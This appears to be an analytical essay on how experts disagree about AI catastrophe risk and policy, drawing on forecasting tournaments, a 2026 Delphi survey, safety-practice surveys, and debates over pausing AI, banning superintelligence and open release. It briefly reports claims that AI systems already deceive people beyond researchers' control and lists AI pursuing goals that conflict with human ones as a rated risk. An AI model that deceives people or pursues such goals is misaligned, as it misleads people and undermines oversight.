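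Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so these track records don't settle the dispute. The result isn't conclusive, because a few dozen questions measure individual skill imprecisely and only some of them were about AI. Participants were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but individually they were no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

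A later proof suggests that experts were still underestimating AI in 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that the institute's expert panel gave AI a 60% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The panel gave its answers in August and September 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Mowshowitz reports that Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, only 14 months later.

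The Riemann proof is also a spectacular event that should barely affect the dispute about risk. In the 2023 collaboration, participants forecast whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. The median probability was 20% among the sceptics and 10% among the concerned group. If it happened, the median sceptic would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12%, compared with 0.10% if it didn't. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 20% instead of about 24%. The proof may not meet the exact terms of that question, but neither group expected progress in mathematics to change its estimate of the risk much.

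Another of the project's questions may be heading towards an answer that widens the gap. The question was whether at least three of the five alignment researchers whose views mattered most to the concerned group would halve their estimates of AI risk by 2030. The five were Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Christiano and Soares both sounded alarmed about AI in 2026, and if neither halves his estimate, the other three would all have to. If fewer than three do, the median concerned participant expected to raise their own estimate to about 32%, while the median sceptic expected to leave theirs unchanged.

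Superforecasters have changed their minds about timing. In the tournament, they expected slower progress than the experts did. In spring 2026, superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2047 as their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, while the experts gave 2050. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

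No published study appears to have asked the people in the tournament or the collaboration for their forecasts again, so it is harder to say whether anyone's estimate of the risk has moved. The closest comparison is with the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026, reported by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel's median expert put the risk of a catastrophe of the same scale by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. Even the higher figure is below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022. The panel includes economists and policy specialists, so this doesn't show that AI experts have become less worried. But there is no sign that four years of surprisingly fast progress have made experts think a catastrophe is more likely.

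The sceptics' most informative question will be a more direct test for the other side. In 2023, the median sceptic gave a 5% chance that in 2030 the tournament's median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The median concerned participant put that chance at 30%.

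## Do experts who disagree about the risk also disagree about what to do?

The estimated risk is only one of the numbers needed to decide what to do. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk but do 1 unit of harm itself. Someone who gives catastrophe a 5% chance expects 50 units of harm, so the measure saves them 5 units and is well worth adopting. A pause in AI development would remove half of the risk but do 50 units of harm. It would save the same person only 25 units, so they should oppose it.

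Each action has a break-even probability, above which it is worth its cost:

break-even probability = cost of the action ÷ (share of the risk it removes × cost of the catastrophe)

This is 1 ÷ (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%, for the safety measure, and 50 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000), or 10%, for the pause.

| Chance of catastrophe | Units the measure saves (cost 1) | Units the pause saves (cost 50) | Worth doing |
|---|---|---|---|
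| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.5 | Neither |
| 5% | 5 | 25 | The measure only |
| 20% | 20 | 100 | Both |
| 50% | 50 | 250 | Both |

People who put the risk at 5% and 50% agree about the measure but disagree about the pause. People at 9% and 11% also disagree about the pause, although their estimates are only two points apart, while people at 20% and 50% agree about both. If the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey all accepted the costs in this example, most would support the measure but, going by their answers to the question with no time limit, at most 47% would support the pause.

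They would not all accept those figures. If other countries kept building AI, a pause might remove only a twentieth of the risk. Its break-even probability would then be 100%, so even someone certain of catastrophe would expect no net benefit from it. But someone who counts the loss of future generations might put the harm from catastrophe at 10,000 units, and would then find the original pause worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe were above 1%.

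### What 272 experts said after three rounds

The Delphi method collects expert judgments in rounds. Experts answer privately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland used it to study 24 AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ran rounds in September, October and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries.

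The experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was in the five years to 2030. They did this twice, assuming first that companies and governments take no further action, and then that they make "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts. The table gives the average chance of a catastrophic outcome for some of the risks.

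| Risk | No further action | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without further action, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic efforts, it stayed above 10% for five of them and above 5% for all 24.

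These figures look far more alarming than other experts' forecasts, mainly because the definition of a catastrophe is so much broader. It includes more than a million deaths (about one in 8,000 people alive), more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. According to the scale published by MIT FutureTech, experts had to rate an outcome by its most severe type of harm, so a loss of that size would count even if nobody died. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some estimates put current annual damage above that. An expert who thinks extinction is practically impossible could easily give a 20% chance to a catastrophe of this kind.

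The 18 risks also can't be combined into one overall forecast. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the same disaster could count as several of the risks, and Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask about the combined probability.

Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, says in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) that people would treat risks at this level as intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. Anyone who applies the same threshold to AI should want strong action whether they put the risk at 10% or 50%, because both exceed it.

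### Persuasion or conformity?

The experts were still far apart after three rounds. The published averages don't show how much the answers varied, but their margins of error allow a rough estimate. For weapons and cyberattacks, the 95% interval around the average runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, and 84 experts said they knew the subject. If all of them answered, the standard deviation was about 29 percentage points. The same calculation gives about 27 points for dangerous capabilities and 20 for false information. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose respondents never saw one another's answers, the standard deviation was 23 points on extinction. The two surveys asked about different events, but these numbers show little sign of convergence.

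Saeri and colleagues do not report how much the answers narrowed between rounds, though they have published their data. They say the experts differed most over how likely catastrophic outcomes were, and disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as AI with goals of its own. The written comments on that risk show why. One expert expected AI to complete 40-to-80-hour engineering tasks by 2030, which would allow sustained attacks on infrastructure. Another thought that AI has no goals, so the harm would come from human values imprinted on the model.

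Even a clear narrowing of the answers would be hard to interpret. Experts might move because a colleague's argument persuaded them, because they had misread a definition the first time, or because they didn't like being the odd one out. Anonymity helps, since nobody can tell which answer to copy from a famous professor. But participants saw histograms of the group's answers as well as its reasons, so they could move towards the most common answer without accepting any argument. The spread can also shrink if people with unusual views drop out, and 58 of the 272 participants did not complete all three rounds. The survey software may have worked against narrowing, because it filled in each person's earlier answers and so made them easy to leave unchanged.

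The organisers could separate these causes with an experiment that shows some experts only the written reasons, some only the histogram, and a third group neither. If the experts who saw only the histogram moved as much as those who saw only the reasons, most of the narrowing would be conformity. The third group would show how far people move just from thinking again.

The experts agreed more about who should act. For almost every risk, the median expert held AI developers and governments highly or primarily responsible, and gave the public much less responsibility. Saeri and colleagues found that consensus was most common on the highest ratings. This is partly arithmetic, because a median of 5 on a five-point scale requires at least half of the group to choose 5, whereas a median of 3 can occur when hardly anyone chose 3.

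Some experts dissented. One compared AI to a knife and argued that manufacturers would make blunt knives if they carried most of the blame for stabbings. Another compared developers to social media platforms, which are better placed than their users to stop false stories spreading. This disagreement is about who ought to be liable, so more data would not settle it.

The study also had no questions about which policies would work. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists enforceable rules and international coordination among the implications that "experts point to", but these were inferred from the participants' ratings. Many of the participants did put their names to the paper, though.

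### Cheap precautions and costly ones

The most detailed survey of experts' views on safety practices is now more than three years old. In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and non-profit groups about 50 practices that companies trying to build AGI might adopt (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). On average, 85% agreed that companies should adopt each one.

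| Companies building AGI should... | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks of powerful models before deploying them | 50 of 51 | 0 |
| Commission outside audits of powerful models | 50 of 51 | 1 |
| Pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 47 of 51 | 2 |
| Not open-source powerful models unless they can show it is safe enough | 43 of 51 | 7 |
| Not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones | 21 of 37 | 6 |
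| Notify other companies before deploying powerful models | 16 of 38 | 5 |

Support was nearly unanimous for checks that cost a company little, and weaker for a rule that would stop it releasing a model far more capable than its rivals', as the break-even calculation predicts. The pause is an exception. It could be very expensive, yet 47 people backed it, but the word "sufficiently" let each of them decide which capabilities would trigger one. Someone who expects no such capability for 50 years loses nothing by promising to pause. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement throughout the survey.

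The sample leaned heavily towards people who already worked on the safety or governance of AGI, and about half worked for AI companies. Company staff agreed with the list more than academics did. They supported the pause less, averaging 1.4 on a scale from −2 to 2 against 1.9 for everyone else, although chance could explain that difference. Nobody gave a probability of catastrophe, so the survey cannot show that worried and unworried people want the same precautions.

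Other evidence suggests that experts who disagree about the risk often agree about what to do. Most of the experts in Field's survey thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and people on opposing sides of the debate who wrote a joint article in 2025 agreed that developers should accept audits. The 2023 AI Impacts survey found broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks deserves higher priority, but disagreement about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. More safety research is a small sacrifice compared with slowing the whole field down.

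Experts also tend to want more regulation. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* reports that they, like the public, worry more about too little government regulation than about too much. This doesn't settle what the rules should say or who should write them. CoinGeek's *AI regulation insights expert survey reveals key findings* describes a survey that asked more than 200 American computer science professors who should regulate AI. A new federal agency was the most popular choice, while 22% preferred a global body or treaty and 16% preferred Congress.

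Foreign policy experts doubt that any of these bodies will manage it. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that only 5% expect domestic institutions to keep pace with AI, and more than 70% think a serious accident is the most likely trigger for change. These predictions affect which policies experts prefer, because someone who expects a rule to fail has less reason to support it.

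### Similar forecasts, different policies

By contrast, economists with similar forecasts want different policies. In a survey by Karger and colleagues, every group had a median growth forecast of 2.5% a year. Karger and colleagues also asked respondents whether the United States should adopt each of six policies, and the table shows the level of support for four of them.

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
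|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for workers whom automation displaces | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| Larger and longer unemployment benefits | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| A federal job for any adult who wants one | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

All four groups support retraining. The public is about four times as likely as economists to support a job guarantee. Karger and colleagues call this gap disproportionate to the modest differences between the two groups' forecasts.

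The economists opposed the job guarantee even though they expected it to raise the share of adults working or looking for work by a percentage point by 2030, more than any of the other five policies and twice as much as retraining. They expected better unemployment benefits to have no effect on growth or employment, but most supported them anyway. Their preferences must depend on something other than their forecasts for growth and employment, such as the cost to taxpayers, the usefulness of the guaranteed jobs, or how much security they think society owes to people who lose work.

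Some respondents may have objected to the funding. Each policy came with its own tax, which for the monthly payment was 15% on all goods and services. Respondents counted as supporters only if they wanted the policy with at most minor changes. An economist who likes the idea of a basic income but would pay for it differently would probably have answered no.

### Pausing AI and banning superintelligence

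In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement.

Supporters think a ban would prevent a great deal of harm while sacrificing very little. Improve the News' *Open Letter Calls for Superintelligence Development Ban* summarises their argument about harm: AI systems already deceive people in ways that researchers can't fully control, and competition is making them more powerful. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the actor Stephen Fry says that people can get the most from AI without ever building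 superintelligence. If he is right, a ban would be worthwhile even if the probability of catastrophe is low.

Critics reply that a pause would sacrifice a lot and do little to reduce the risk. *Coalition calls for ban on superintelligent AI development amid safety fears* lists the usual questions: whether anyone can halt progress globally, who would enforce a ban, and what happens if some countries ignore it. A country that stopped alone would give up the benefits while removing little of the danger, as in the example where a pause removes only a twentieth of the risk. Supporters can answer that this is a reason for a treaty. Peter Slattery, one of the Delphi researchers, told the University of Queensland that laws and treaties may become necessary because competing companies and governments have little incentive to slow down alone. People who agree about the technology can easily disagree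 about whether rivals would comply, since that is a question about politics.

Another problem is that the ban would be lifted only after a broad consensus on safety, which could take decades because experts' estimates of the risk are so far apart. Someone who puts the risk at 30% would see the lack of consensus as a reason to wait, while someone who puts it at 0.1% would object that the condition gives the most worried scientists a veto over an enormously useful technology.

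It is hard to say how many experts support a ban. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "experts want to ban it", but signatures don't show how many experts disagree, as with the 2023 statement on extinction. He also said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to include everyone in the institute's poll except the 5% who supported unregulated development, so it would include people who want only light rules. In the same poll, 64% thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe.

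The proposal has since reached Congress. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would halt "advanced" AI development until a new regulator sets rules, and would ban superintelligence outright. In September 2026 Common Dreams reported that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported it. The pollsters asked about the temporary pause and the permanent ban together, so the result doesn't show how many would accept only one of them. No published survey appears to have asked a broad sample of AI experts about both policies and the probability of catastrophe. Such a survey would be needed to find out how closely experts' disagreements about policy match their disagreements about risk.

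### Releasing models openly

Open release means publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run or modify it. Opponents point out that a developer can't recall a published model, screen its users or stop them from removing its safeguards. Supporters say that outsiders can study an open model properly, and that keeping the best models closed leaves a few companies with too much power.

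In the Delphi results, experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe and concentration of power an 18% chance. Restricting release should reduce the first risk but could increase the second. Two people who accept both figures could therefore disagree about whether to restrict release, depending on which risk they think a restriction would change more.

Experts might also disagree about whether a restriction can last. In the survey that Brandt and Segal describe, 46% expected the ability to develop the most advanced AI to stay with a few actors until 2035, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. If it will spread anyway, keeping models closed only delays this, though the delay could still be valuable if defenders use it to fix their software.

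The seven people who rejected the 2023 survey's rule on open-sourcing didn't necessarily favour releasing dangerous models. The rule required a company to show that release was safe enough, and they may have thought that anyone who wants to restrict a model should have to show that it is dangerous.

### Harm now and harm later

Experts also disagree about which dangers deserve attention first. Saeri and colleagues asked all 272 participants to choose the three risks that most concerned them. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, but only 26.8% of participants picked it, while 23.5% picked concentration of power and 22.1% picked large-scale disinformation and surveillance. The top concerns also differed from the severity ratings. For example, relying too much on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but 20th for severity.

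Priorities also vary by profession. In a survey of people who work in national security, conducted between April and July 2026, 72% ranked deliberate misuse by adversaries among the top three threats (Institute for Security and Technology, *AI and the future of national security*).

Experts who put present harms first argue that there is better evidence for these harms and that people are already suffering from them. One Delphi participant was most worried about biased systems, misinformation and AI-assisted fraud because they "don't depend on speculative breakthroughs". Another described a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die waiting for one.

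The case for putting future harms first is that they could be far larger and impossible to undo, and that precautions take years to develop. After a harm becomes known, a society can compensate a patient or at least correct a formula for the next one, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. People who think extinction very unlikely may accept this reasoning and still think the money would do more good elsewhere.

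The two groups compete for research funding and legislators' time, but some of the same policies would serve both. Someone worried about biased hiring software and someone worried about extinction could both support compulsory audits but disagree about what the auditors should test.
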